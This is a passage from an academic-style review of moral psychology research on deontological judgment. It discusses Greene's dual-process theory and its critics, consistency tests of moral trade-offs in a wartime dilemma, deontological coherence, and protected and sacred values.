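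They report that psychological value theory accounts for over 90% of the variation in people's choices and response times. Greene's theory offers nothing this precise. But if researchers estimate the starting point from people's answers to the footbridge case, it is a free parameter, and the theory describes the difference between the cases without predicting it. To predict it, they would have to say beforehand which features of a case move the starting point and how far.

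### What people say they relied on

Researchers can also ask people how they decided. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2026) presents a questionnaire for this purpose. After deciding what to do in a dilemma, people rate how far they relied on rules, consequences, intuition and deliberation, answering three questions about each on a scale from 0 to 100. The dilemmas are more realistic than trolley cases. In one, a surgeon can give a heart to the older patient who is next on the waiting list or to a younger patient with a better chance of survival.

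Among 380 participants, those who relied more on rules reported relying less on intuition (a correlation of −0.31). If deontological judgments usually come from intuition, that correlation should be positive. Reliance on rules had almost no relation to deliberation (−0.03). Reliance on consequences was associated with more deliberation (0.68), as Greene's theory predicts, but also with more intuition (0.37). When Cheung and colleagues used all four scores and two existing questionnaires to predict people's choices, only the scores for rules and consequences significantly predicted those choices.

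Some of these correlations may come from how the questions were worded. One question about deliberation asks how much people considered the anticipated consequences, and one about consequences asks how much they based their choice on them, so the two scores were bound to rise together. People may also be wrong about how they decided. Someone who reacted emotionally to the thought of torture might sincerely report that she was following a rule against it. Greene has argued that deontological reasoning is often a rationalization of emotional intuitions, and Cheung and colleagues think their results are compatible with this.

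A rule about waiting lists is a public policy that a surgeon has to learn, and breaking it may not set off an alarm. In the dilemmas where following the rule meant acting, including the waiting-list dilemma, people who reported relying more on intuition were more likely to break the rule. So the findings are good evidence that following rules differs from following intuition, but weaker evidence about whether an alarm explains judgments in the footbridge case.

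### What an alarm predicts and rules do not

A rule-based account such as Mikhail's implies that two acts with the same relevant structure should get the same verdict. If an alarm influences verdicts, they could also depend on physical details that no plausible rule mentions. Greene and his colleagues tested this in 2009 with several versions of the footbridge case. About a third of participants approved of pushing the man, whether with bare hands or a pole. About 60% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor onto the track, whether the switch was beside him or some distance away. Touch and distance therefore mattered little compared with what the researchers called personal force, in which the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim.

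Mikhail's rules forbid both the push and the trapdoor, because each uses the man's body as a means without his consent. He could treat the difference in how people judge the two cases as a performance error, like a tired speaker's bad grammar, but the difference is large. Few deontologists would say that killing a man with a trapdoor is much easier to justify than killing him with a pole.

The same study also found, in favour of the rules, that personal force made a difference only when the harm was a means of saving the five. In one case, a man has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and he knows that he will knock somebody off on the way. About 80% of participants approved, even though he would kill the person with the force of his own body. An alarm that responded only to physical violence should have gone off here too. The doctrine of double effect correctly predicts the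 judgment in this case but not in the trapdoor case, which personal force alone does predict.

Greene had already separated the dual-process theory from any account of what triggers the alarm. The trigger could be personal force, intention, physical contact or some combination, and he pointed out that a single system could in principle apply a weighted combination of such features together with a utilitarian principle. The dual-process theory therefore doesn't explain which features of a case set off the alarm, and Mikhail's rules might be part of the answer.

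The two accounts also make different predictions about unfamiliar harms. If the alarm comes from past punishment, as in Cushman's version, killing someone by a method nobody has seen or imagined should at first feel less wrong than pushing him to his death, even with the same intention and outcome. If people instead apply a rule against intentional battery or homicide, they should condemn both methods equally from the start.

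## Would a two-process explanation discredit deontology?

If emotional alarms produce most deontological judgments, philosophers who defend those judgments may be inventing reasons for what they already feel. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene argues that deontological philosophy is largely this kind of rationalization. The title comes from Nietzsche, who joked that Kant had defended popular prejudices in language only scholars could follow.

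Greene compares deontologists to a hypothetical friend, Alice, who goes on many dates. She praises some people for their wit and complains that others are self-absorbed. But she has liked everyone taller than six foot four and nobody shorter, so her talk of wit looks like a rationalization, even if she believes it. Real people rationalized in a similar way in an experiment where they chose among identical pairs of tights. They tended to prefer those on the right of the display, but explained their choice by the knit or the sheerness.

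Greene's argument has five steps:

1. Alarm-like emotions produce most characteristically deontological judgments, while reasoning about costs and benefits produces characteristically consequentialist ones.
2. People who don't know what caused their judgments tend to make up plausible reasons for them.
3. Because of how the emotions evolved, they respond to features that don't matter morally, such as whether a harm is "up close and personal".
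4. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if they matched moral truths that philosophers had discovered by reason.
5. So deontological philosophy is probably a rationalization of these emotions, and it is "exceedingly unlikely" that any coherent theory fits our moral intuitions.

Greene applies this argument to punishment as well as to trolley cases. Kant held that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when it does no good, and many people feel this too. Greene thinks the desire to punish evolved because punishment kept groups cooperating. In his view, a direct taste for punishing was a simpler solution than the ability to work out when punishment would help. People would then want to punish wrongdoers even when it was useless, whether or not wrongdoers actually deserved it.

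### Are the alarms deontological?

Many philosophers would object to Greene's labels because, in their view, a judgment made from feeling rather than respect for a duty isn't deontological. Greene replies with a story about islanders whose dictionary defines their word for water as a drinkable liquid. When a girl shows an elder some ice, he insists that it can't be the same substance, and so misses what water really is. Greene suggests that philosophers may be missing what deontology really is in the same way.

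In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) thinks that claiming "deontology" refers to a process in the brain is like claiming that the name of a mathematical conjecture refers to digestion. Water could turn out to be a different substance from the one people had in mind, but a theory about what is right could hardly turn out to be a brain process. Greene can still ask why people accept the theory, which is all he needs for his argument.

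Guy Kahane argues that studies like Greene's confuse the content of a judgment with the process behind it. In the footbridge case, the deontological answer is also the one that feels right to most people, so an experiment using that case can't show whether emotion is linked to deontological judgments or to intuitive judgments in general. In Kant's case of the would-be murderer, the deontological answer is counterintuitive. Most people feel strongly that they should lie to save their friend, which also has the better consequences. Someone who refuses because lying is wrong has presumably reached that verdict by reasoning against the feeling.

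Greene, discussing the same example, accepts that people can reach deontological verdicts by reasoning but thinks they seldom do. Modern Kantians are embarrassed by Kant's view about the murderer and try to explain it away. Greene's advice for predicting which parts of Kant they will reject is to "follow the emotions". The observation is shrewd, but in making it Greene concedes Kahane's point that the experiments need to include cases where deontology is counterintuitive.

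Greene reported a more direct test in his 2010 working notes, *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*. He and his colleagues had used a brain scanner to compare two kinds of disapproval. People who condemned the push on the footbridge had more activity in a region associated with emotion. People who condemned turning a trolley away from one person and onto five had more in a region associated with reasoning. Both judgments seem obvious, so the difference is not simply between an intuitive answer and a counterintuitive one. But almost any deontologist would also condemn killing five people to save one, so the scans are better at distinguishing reasons for disapproval than moral theories.

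In *Deontology Defended*, Heinzelmann (2018) accepts Greene's definitions but denies that alarm-like emotions produce specifically deontological judgments. She thinks the evidence fits at least as well with the rival view that emotion determines all moral judgments, including utilitarian ones.

An experiment that Greene cites illustrates her objection. Researchers hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust on reading a particular word, such as "often". The participants then read about a student representative who often picks topics of broad interest for discussion. Many of those who felt the disgust rated his behaviour as somewhat wrong, and one explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." The disgust made them condemn him, though he broke no duty that any deontologist has proposed. Emotion can also favour the act with the best results, as when the sight of a drowning child moves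 someone to help.

Greene thinks utilitarian judgment involves emotions too, but that they work like a currency, registering how much each thing matters, while the emotions behind deontological judgment work like an alarm, which simply commands or forbids. This might explain why rights seem absolute until the stakes are extreme, as when a trolley is heading for the detonator of a nuclear bomb. Berker objects that Greene's only evidence for the distinction is how the cases feel to him. The patients with damaged emotional regions, who approved of harmful acts far more often, give it some indirect support. But their answers don't show that they lacked an attachment to duties rather than a horror of violence, which many utilitarians share.

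### From an emotion to a mistake

Even if emotion does cause deontological judgments, they might be correct. Suppose Alice felt a flutter whenever she met someone kind. The flutter would predict whom she liked as well as height does in Greene's story, but it would confirm her explanation that she likes people for qualities such as kindness. Her explanation fails in Greene's story because she is responding to height instead. To discredit deontology, Greene therefore has to show that the emotions behind deontological judgments respond to things that don't matter morally.

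Berker points out that many philosophers regard emotions as a way of detecting what matters, so a judgment isn't unreliable just because it is emotional. Nor is it unreliable just because it has an evolutionary history, since consequentialist intuitions have one too. He thinks Greene's best argument is that deontological judgments respond to morally irrelevant features. But deleting the word "emotional" from that argument wouldn't weaken it. The argument depends on an intuition about which features matter morally, and brain scans don't supply that intuition.

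Greene largely accepts this, but denies that it leaves science with nothing to do. In Greene's notes he compares his argument to one about juries. Research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. It doesn't follow that any of the decisions are unfair unless race ought to be irrelevant, which is a moral premise. Yet nobody would say that the research contributes nothing. He argues in the same way about the footbridge:

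- People's judgments depend on whether the agent uses personal force, which is why more of them approve of the trapdoor than of the push.
- Personal force is morally irrelevant.
- So people's judgments about such cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

This is a good argument. Berker is right that it needs a moral premise, but deontologists and utilitarians can both accept that premise. Greene also concedes that brain scans are not essential to the argument, since a questionnaire was enough to reveal the effect of personal force.

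However, the argument doesn't show which judgments are mistaken. If personal force is irrelevant, the push and the trapdoor deserve the same verdict. A utilitarian can say that the alarm wrongly makes people condemn the push, while a Kantian can say that it should also go off at the trapdoor, which kills the man just as surely. Greene replies that utilitarian reasoning can't be the source of the difference, because it considers only the number of lives, which is the same in both cases. This explains where the difference comes from, but it doesn't show that people would judge better if the alarm were silent both times.

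Berker also doubts that anyone has found what the alarm responds to. In one of Kamm's cases, five people are sitting on a giant turntable, and a bystander can push it out of the trolley's path only by ramming it into someone else. That counts as a personal harm on Greene's original definition, yet Kamm thinks the push is permissible. Greene tested a version of the case and agreed that it was a counterexample. Once researchers find the right features, some may seem morally important. Personal force seems irrelevant to almost everyone, but using someone as a means does not, and Greene accepts that this also affects people's judgments. He suspects that this effect is a by-product of how the brain represents actions. Many deontologists would ask why the distinction couldn't still be morally sound.

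Berker adds that a deontologist can equally object that consequentialist judgments leave out something relevant, such as the fact that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another. Greene answers that intuitions matter more to deontologists, who build their theories to fit them, while consequentialists can reject any intuition that conflicts with their theory. This difference is real, but consequentialists also need some reason to believe that only results matter, and knowing exactly which results they are counting doesn't give them one.

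### Is the match a coincidence?

In a comment published with Greene's chapter, the philosopher Mark Timmons points out that the charge of coincidence assumes that moral truths exist independently of what people think. Some deontologists deny this. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that moral principles are correct if people could justify them to one another. If moral truth is whatever careful reflection on our judgments would lead to, it is no coincidence that the truth resembles those judgments.

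Greene replies that reflecting on unreliable intuitions produces unreliable conclusions ("garbage in, garbage out"). Suppose people feel obliged to save a nearby drowning child but not starving children far away, and feel this difference only because their ancestors could never help distant strangers. If the difference survives reflection, the resulting "truth" depends on an accident of evolution, and if it doesn't, the resulting theory may no longer be deontological.

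The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. Reflection could lead us to reject distance and personal force as morally irrelevant but keep promises, gratitude and the distinction between means and side effects. Distance isn't part of Ross's duty of beneficence, nor is personal force part of the doctrine of double effect. To discredit what remains, Greene would have to show that each of the other features is irrelevant too. He expects science to show this eventually, and calls doing so his "grand ambition".

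### Unfamiliar problems

Greene's book *Moral Tribes* (2013) relies less on irrelevant features. As Heinzelmann explains, it compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic settings are quick and work well for ordinary portraits and landscapes, but a photographer who tries something new has to adjust the camera by hand. With the details that Greene gives in his notes, the argument runs:

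1. Automatic moral reactions come from trial and error, whether in a person's own life, in their culture or in the evolution of the species.
2. Where nobody has had the relevant experience, it would be "a kind of cognitive miracle" if these reactions worked well.
3. Deontological judgments come from automatic reactions, and consequentialist ones from deliberate reasoning.
4. So people facing an unfamiliar problem should rely on consequentialist reasoning.

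This argument is more favorable to deontology than the earlier one. Greene thinks it is good that people don't normally calculate whether to keep a promise. His main examples of unfamiliar problems are global warming and distant poverty.

It is harder to say which other problems are unfamiliar. Bammel (2024), in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, reports that Greene counts as unfamiliar almost every moral question on which people's intuitions disagree. But disagreement is a poor guide to inexperience. People have been punishing one another for millennia and still disagree about why. Hauser's volunteers overwhelmingly agreed in rejecting the push, though presumably none of them had ever faced such a choice.

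The step from deliberate reasoning to consequentialism is also doubtful. Greene's own description of the manual mode includes applying explicit moral rules and checking them for consistency. A doctor who works through Horty's defaults to decide whether to break a confidence is reasoning deliberately, and the defaults are duties. Greene replies that deontologists' intuitions tightly constrain their reasoning. That may be true, but then deontologists should let their intuitions constrain it less. Consequentialist reasoning also has trouble with new problems, since it depends on predicting results that nobody has seen before.

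Bammel objects that the theory requires two separate systems in the brain. If the brain is one network whose parts constantly influence each other, researchers should expect only differences of degree between kinds of judgment. This objection matters more for the camera argument than for the one about personal force, which would work equally well if a single system produced every judgment. Greene later accepted that utilitarian answers also come to mind quickly, which creates a similar difficulty because being automatic then does less to distinguish deontological answers.

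*Moral Tribes* also argues that utilitarianism could serve as a common standard for groups with different moralities, because everyone has much the same capacity for reasoning, while automatic reactions vary with culture. This is a practical recommendation that could be good even if utilitarianism were false. In the earlier chapter, Greene described consequentialist principles as "not true" but the best available standard for public decisions.

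### Three separate conclusions

Discussions of Greene's work often run together three claims:

- **Emotional causes:** emotions produce people's deontological judgments.
- **No system:** no coherent set of principles fits those judgments.
- **No justification:** any principles that did fit them would be unjustified.

Deontological judgments could be systematic even if emotions cause them. The learned aversions in Cushman's theory could help produce the same verdicts as an additive threshold. Emotional alarms can also follow rules, and Greene says that Mikhail's ideas may help explain what triggers them. Greene doubts that there is a system because he thinks our emotional dispositions are a "hodgepodge" with a hodgepodge of causes, but English has a grammar despite its messy history. Researchers have to test rules to find out whether a manageable set fits people's judgments.

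A moral judgment caused by emotion can still be justified, unless the emotion responds to morally irrelevant features. Greene has good evidence that this happens when emotions respond to personal force, but he hasn't shown that it happens with most of Ross's duties.

If people's moral judgments followed no system, deontologists who treat those judgments as evidence would have to give up some of them. They could keep principles that fit the rest, as a scientist can keep a theory after discarding faulty measurements. But they would need an independent reason for calling the discarded judgments faulty. Otherwise, they would be fitting the evidence to the theory.

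Principles can be systematic without being justified. A jury that always punished defendants of one race more harshly would follow a simple rule, and an observer could use that rule to predict the sentences. So even if Greene were right that nothing justifies deontological principles, they might still be the best model of how people judge.

### Psychology without a moral standard of error

The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell, who have developed a model of their own, argue that psychology should not use any ethical theory as its standard of error. Because the right answers about probability were not in dispute, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky could show that people's shortcuts lead to errors. Berker points out that there is no such agreement in ethics. Calling the refusal to push a man off a footbridge a faulty shortcut assumes that pushing him is right. A Kantian psychologist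 could just as easily treat people's willingness to lie to a murderer as the bias that needs explaining.

The choice of standard can change what a finding seems to mean. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex improves patients' judgment about these dilemmas by a utilitarian standard but worsens it by a deontological one. Berker notes that many such patients also make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which is a reason to hesitate before treating them as models of clear thinking. A psychologist can report all this and try to explain it without deciding which answers are correct.

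Psychologists who follow Holyoak and Powell's advice can still discover mistakes by comparing people's judgments with standards those people accept. A juror may sincerely deny that race should affect a sentence but be harsher on black defendants. Someone who condemns the push and approves of the trapdoor may agree, when asked, that muscle power makes no moral difference. That person has a reason to change one of the verdicts, but psychological findings can't show which.

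## Do people weigh moral values consistently?

Trolley cases offer only two options, so they can't show whether people would rather save some of the lives on each side. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) wrote a dilemma that included such compromises. They gave it to the same people many times with different numbers so they could check whether each person's answers were consistent.

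In the dilemma, country A is certain to win a long war against country B. B's rulers started the war against the will of its civilians, and all the soldiers are conscripts. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers but almost no civilians will die. If A bombs B's population until 4 million civilians are dead, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose a mixture, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants answered according to what they felt was morally right.

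Sparing all the civilians counts as the deontological answer, and killing all 4 million as the utilitarian one, because it leaves the most people alive. Anything in between, such as killing 2 million civilians to save 3 million soldiers, is a compromise.

In the study, 1,745 American adults each answered 21 versions of the dilemma under two framings. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Everyone saw the baseline framing, in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers wanted the war. For the other framing, 845 people read that the civilians supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered. Six of the 21 versions allowed only the two extreme answers, as a trolley case does.

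Most participants (71%) compromised at least once under one framing or the other. Occasional accidental choices can't explain this, because people who compromised chose an intermediate option 58% of the time when there was one.

### A test of consistency

A person who weighs lives by one stable ranking should make consistent choices. Economists test this with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Choosing an option reveals that a person ranks it at least as high as the others on offer. Assuming that more survivors are better, each choice also implies how the person ranks some options that were not on offer. A person violates GARP when these implied rankings conflict.

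Suppose someone would kill all 4 million civilians in the war above. In another version, 7 million soldiers are at risk and killing 2 million civilians would save them all, but this time the same person would kill nobody. These two answers lead to a contradiction:

1. In the first war, the person ranks killing 4 million civilians at least as high as letting 6 million soldiers die.
2. Letting 6 million soldiers die is better than letting 7 million die.
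3. In the second war, the person ranks letting 7 million soldiers die at least as high as killing 2 million civilians.
4. Killing 2 million civilians is better than killing 4 million.

Killing 4 million civilians would therefore have to rank above itself. The person is willing to kill when each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers, but not when it saves 3.5. Inconsistencies can also arise from longer chains of answers across several versions, and someone who answers all 21 versions can commit up to 152 violations.

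GARP tests only consistency. People satisfy it if they always kill every civilian, if they never kill any, or if they kill them all whenever each death saves more than three soldiers.

Guzmán and colleagues compared the participants with simulated people. Some simulated people answered at random. Others responded to the numbers as participants did on average, but drew each answer from a different participant. A third group copied perfectly consistent participants, except for one answer changed at random. The table gives the results for the baseline framing.

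| Group | Never violated GARP | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 61 |
| Simulated: average response to the numbers | About 0% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one slip | 39% | 1 |

Anyone with steady views should be more consistent than the second simulated group, because it mixes the answers of people with different values. The comparison with a single slip is more impressive, since even the participants who compromised were more consistent than that.

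Their answers also changed sensibly between framings. In every version, participants on average saved the most soldiers when the civilians supported the war and the fewest when the soldiers had volunteered. Only 31% of individuals ever moved in the wrong direction, by sparing more civilians when they supported the war or saving more soldiers when they had volunteered. Most people who changed their answers between framings still never violated GARP within either framing.

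### A formula for the average answer

Guzmán and colleagues then looked for a "rightness function", which gives each option a score so that the option with the highest score is the one that feels most right. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, the function that fitted the average answers is

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) × c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here α is the weight of civilians, from 0 to 1, and 1−α is the weight of soldiers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the answer responds to the number of soldiers saved per civilian death. The estimates of σ were all close to 2. At exactly 2, the formula simplifies to √(αc) + √((1−α)s), so each further survivor in a group adds a little less than the one before.

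In the baseline framing, α was 0.61 and σ was 1.99. The best answer to the opening version follows in two steps:

1. At the best option, sparing one more civilian adds exactly as much rightness as losing 1.5 soldiers takes away. This is true when s/c = (0.39 / 0.61) × 1.5^1.99, or about 1.43.
2. The options on offer satisfy s = 6 − 1.5c, in millions. Substituting 1.43c for s gives c ≈ 2.05 and s ≈ 2.93.

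The function therefore favours sparing about 2.0 million of the 4 million civilians and saving about 2.9 million of the 6 million soldiers. The same calculation gives quite different answers for the other framings.

| Framing | α | σ | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians support the war | 0.49 | 1.98 | 1.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Nobody is willing | 0.61 | 1.99 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
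| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.88 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

Under the same function, if each civilian death saved three soldiers instead of 1.5, the best answer in the baseline framing would be to save about 65% of the soldiers instead of 49%. The percentage depends on this exchange rate and not on how many soldiers are at risk, and the participants' average answers followed roughly the same pattern.

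Six fitted numbers summarize 63 average answers, which is much better than needing a new weight for every verdict. But the researchers predicted only which way the framings would move people's answers. They had no principle that implied a weight of 0.61 rather than 0.7, and the weight might reflect several principles at once. People might value civilians more because civilians are innocent, because A would be using their deaths to force a surrender, or because bombing a population seems worse than fighting an army. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

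The shape of the function is also hard to defend as a moral principle. If each civilian and each soldier counted the same however many others survived, it would nearly always be best to kill either all the civilians or none, depending on whether each death saved enough soldiers, as under a multiplicative threshold. The function favors a compromise only because a civilian's life adds less when many other civilians survive. Perhaps participants thought it unfair for one group to suffer all the deaths, or were drawn to the middle of whatever range they saw. Like Rawls's indifference curves, the weights can predict judgments without being reasonable.

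The results also don't show that people apply the same weights to different kinds of problems, because each person answered versions of just one story in a session of about 15 minutes. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) points out that real life has no explicit exchange rate like the one between soldiers and civilians, so it is uncertain to what extent people make such trade-offs outside an experiment.

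### The exchange with Greene

Cushman and Greene suggested in 2012 that some moral demands are non-negotiable, unlike ordinary preferences, and called for experiments to test this. On Greene's dual-process account, an alarm-like emotional response should lead people to reject killing any civilians, while weighing costs and benefits should lead them to favour killing all 4 million. If neither response can be partly outweighed, nobody should feel that a compromise is right. Guzmán and colleagues concluded that their results refuted the theory.

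Greene replied in 2023 that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments" and also allows them to respond to the numbers. He cited an earlier paper of his on how the brain integrates emotional aversion with utilitarian assessment. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had missed their main point, that the compromises satisfied GARP. People can respond to the numbers without satisfying GARP, as the simulated people with a median of 45 violations did. They added that the paper Greene cited tested only how acceptable people found extreme acts, not how many civilians a person would think it right to kill.

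Cosmides and colleagues are right that Greene's theory did not predict consistent compromises. Their stronger claim, that no version of it could explain them, doesn't follow, because GARP tests only whether answers fit a stable ranking, which one process or several could produce. Suppose one process assigns value to sparing civilians, with each further civilian adding a little less, while another assigns a fixed value to each soldier saved. If people choose the option with the highest total value, they will often compromise, and they will satisfy GARP. This would be a new version of the theory, and it would give up the non-negotiable alarm.

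It is also uncertain whether the war would set off the alarm Greene had in mind. Guzmán and colleagues thought it would, because the bombing of civilians in the Second World War caused moral outrage and led to new international rules. But in Greene's experiments, people objected much more to pushing a man than to dropping him through a trapdoor, and advising a country on its bombing is even less like pushing. A better test would add intermediate options to the footbridge case, such as pushing some of the bystanders to save some of the workers.

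Guzmán and colleagues also argue that the participants can't have reached their answers by conscious reasoning, because to avoid contradictions a person would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between options. But people can make consistent compromises by consciously following a simple rule, without remembering their earlier answers. For example, someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers is choosing as if to maximize c × s, and so satisfies GARP except where the options are too coarse to allow an exact half. Most participants can't have been following this rule, since on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

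### Deontological coherence

The rightness function assumes that people first settle how much each value matters and then find the best option. In *Deontological Coherence* (2016), Holyoak and Powell propose that the verdict also affects the values. They treat duties and rights as soft constraints, which means a good judgment satisfies as many as possible, but any of them can give way. On their theory, when duties and rights conflict, people adjust their beliefs, values and leaning towards a verdict until these support one another.

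The doctor whose patient threatens to kill a former business partner could reach a decision like this:

1. The promise of confidentiality supports silence, and the threat supports a warning. At first the two seem about equally strong.
2. Something small, such as the patient's tone of voice, makes the doctor lean towards a warning.
3. Because of this leaning, the threat seems more serious, and the promise seems less likely to have covered threats.
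4. Both changes strengthen the case for a warning, which changes the doctor's beliefs further. The process ends when nothing pulls strongly the other way.

By then the doctor may feel that the decision was never close. In Horty's default logic, by contrast, the doctor's ranking of the two duties stays the same during the reasoning unless an explicit rule changes it.

Holyoak and Dan Simon had found shifts of this kind in a 1999 experiment. They first asked people their opinions on several points, without mentioning that these would matter in a lawsuit. The participants then read about an investor who had criticized a software company on an electronic bulletin board. The company collapsed and sued him for libel. The disputed points included whether the message had caused the collapse, and whether the law should treat a bulletin board like a newspaper or like a telephone system. At first, a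 person's opinion on one point was only weakly related to their opinion on another. After they reached a verdict, their opinions on most of the points tended to support it, even though the points had no logical connection.

This was a legal dispute, but people's moral principles can shift too. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Powell and John Hummel asked people about a utilitarian principle that most of them strongly endorsed. The participants then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the act that would save the most lives. Their support for the principle fell and was still lower several hours later.

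If weights shift to fit the verdict, researchers can't explain the verdict with weights they measured afterwards. Someone who decides to warn the partner and then rates the promise as unimportant may be reporting a result of the decision rather than its cause. Researchers can avoid this by measuring values before people see the case, as Holyoak and Simon did with opinions. The theory then predicts that people's ratings will move towards the side they choose.

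It is harder to predict which side the doctor will choose. When the considerations are nearly balanced, a small early influence can decide the outcome, so a model could correctly predict that the doctor will end up confident but not what the doctor will do. A modeller also has to decide which beliefs support which others and how strongly, and these choices can add many free parameters.

In the war dilemma, people seem to have kept the weight of a civilian's life fairly stable across the 21 versions, which differed only in their numbers. If they had adjusted it separately in each version, their answers should have contradicted each other much more often. But when the story changed so that the soldiers were volunteers, the average weight of civilians rose from 0.61 to 0.80. The weights may therefore predict answers to the same story with new numbers, but not answers to a new story, unless the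 theory also explains how the story affects the weights.

### Values people refuse to trade

People sometimes refuse to weigh moral values at all. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) discussed values that people resist trading for anything else, especially money. They proposed that these values express absolute rules about actions, not results. If so, people with a protected value should care less about how much harm an act does and more about whether they do it themselves. We would expect both tendencies from someone who accepts a deontological constraint.

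*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of trade-off involving sacred values. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a life for money. A tragic trade-off exchanges one sacred value for another, such as one life for another.

Researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, who runs a hospital. In the tragic version, two boys need a liver transplant and only one liver is available. In the taboo version, Robert can save a five-year-old boy with a transplant that costs $1 million, or spend the money on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he made it only after long thought. Participants then rated his decision, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1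 to 7.

| Trade-off | Quick decision | Long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo (a life or money) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic (one life or another) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants judged Robert more favorably for thinking longer when he chose between two boys, but less favorably when he chose between a boy and money. They were least outraged (1.51) when he quickly decided to save Johnny, and most outraged (5.71) when he thought for a long time and kept the money. Even when he saved Johnny, they were more critical if he had hesitated. Yet a utilitarian would want him to think carefully before spending the million dollars on one patient, because it could buy better equipment and hire doctors who might save others.

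This finding doesn't contradict the results of the war dilemma, which asks people to trade lives for lives. In Tetlock and colleagues' terms, that is a tragic trade-off, where weighing seems appropriate. People might refuse to compromise if killing civilians would save A money instead of lives.

Refusing to trade can also be perfectly consistent. In the war study, 367 participants gave the same extreme answer to every version in both framings, a pattern that can never violate GARP. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that changes in wording did not affect the choices of people with strong protected values but easily swayed people with few such values. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, add that sacred values can make a decision easier, because people don't consider trading them. Judgments that follow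 from an absolute rule may therefore be the easiest of a person's moral judgments to predict, once we know that the person holds the rule.

A rightness function that gives the sacred value a very large weight might fit these refusals, but the weight can't explain why a bribe sometimes makes an offer worse. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study of a possible deal over Iran's nuclear programme. In one version of the deal, the United States would reduce its aid to Israel, and in another it would also pay Iran $40 billion. People who regarded the programme as a sacred value expressed less support and more anger when the deal included the money. If a function counts money as a good, adding money can't lower an offer's score. A model in Dietrich and List's format could still accommodate the finding by counting an insult as a relevant property, if the modeller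 specified beforehand which offers are insulting.

Giving a value infinite weight causes different problems. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that people with a protected value seem to give it infinite utility, and they doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. An infinite weight would also bring back the absolutist's problem with driving, since even a tiny risk to a sacred value would outweigh any ordinary benefit.

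People's refusals are also less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000) found that protected values weaken when people try to think of counterexamples. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that most of the research involves low stakes, and that people must become less deferential to sacred values as the stakes rise, because they can't sacrifice everything for every sacred cause. This fits threshold deontology better than absolutism.

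The evidence that people with protected values ignore quantities is also mixed. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) measured people's preferences in two ways. People with protected values responded less to quantities than other people did under one method, matching the earlier finding, but more under the other. So someone who would not destroy one forest to save ten may still care very much how many forests survive.

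A model that combined refusal with weighing could first check whether an option breaks a taboo, and weigh the options only if none does. It would need a list of each person's taboos, because they vary. In another of Tetlock and colleagues' experiments, 127 students from political groups judged sales of things such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt a child. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly objected. The model would also have to predict how people will think of the choice. If Robert's critics think of the $1 million as money, they will find it shameful that he considers the choice at all, but if they think of it as treatment for other sick children, they will see a tragic choice that he ought to take his time over.

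## How well do rule-based models predict judgments?

Mikhail's rules have no fitted weights, but someone has to diagram each act before the rules can be applied. The rightness function for the war dilemma takes only numbers of lives as input, but it needs two fitted parameters for each framing of a single story. Other models also differ in their inputs, how many parameters they fit, and how well they predict cases not used to build them.

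### Measuring sensitivity to norms

People with strong psychopathic traits are more likely than others to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people. They might care more about saving lives or less about harming someone. A trolley case can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody can choose to save the five without also accepting the killing. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews several models that psychologists have built to separate the two motives.

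One of them, process dissociation, adds dilemmas in which the harmful act does more harm than good. Let U be the probability that a person's answer follows the consequences, and let D be the probability that the person rejects the harm when the consequences don't decide the answer. Then:

- the chance of rejecting a harm that does more good than bad is (1 − U) × D
- the chance of rejecting a harm that does more bad than good is U + (1 − U) × D

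Suppose someone rejects 50% of the beneficial harms and 80% of the others. The difference gives U = 0.3, and D is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Because the model calculates two parameters from two percentages, it fits almost any answers, so a good fit is no evidence for it. D is also ambiguous, because someone who dislikes taking any action would score as high as someone who respects a rule against killing.

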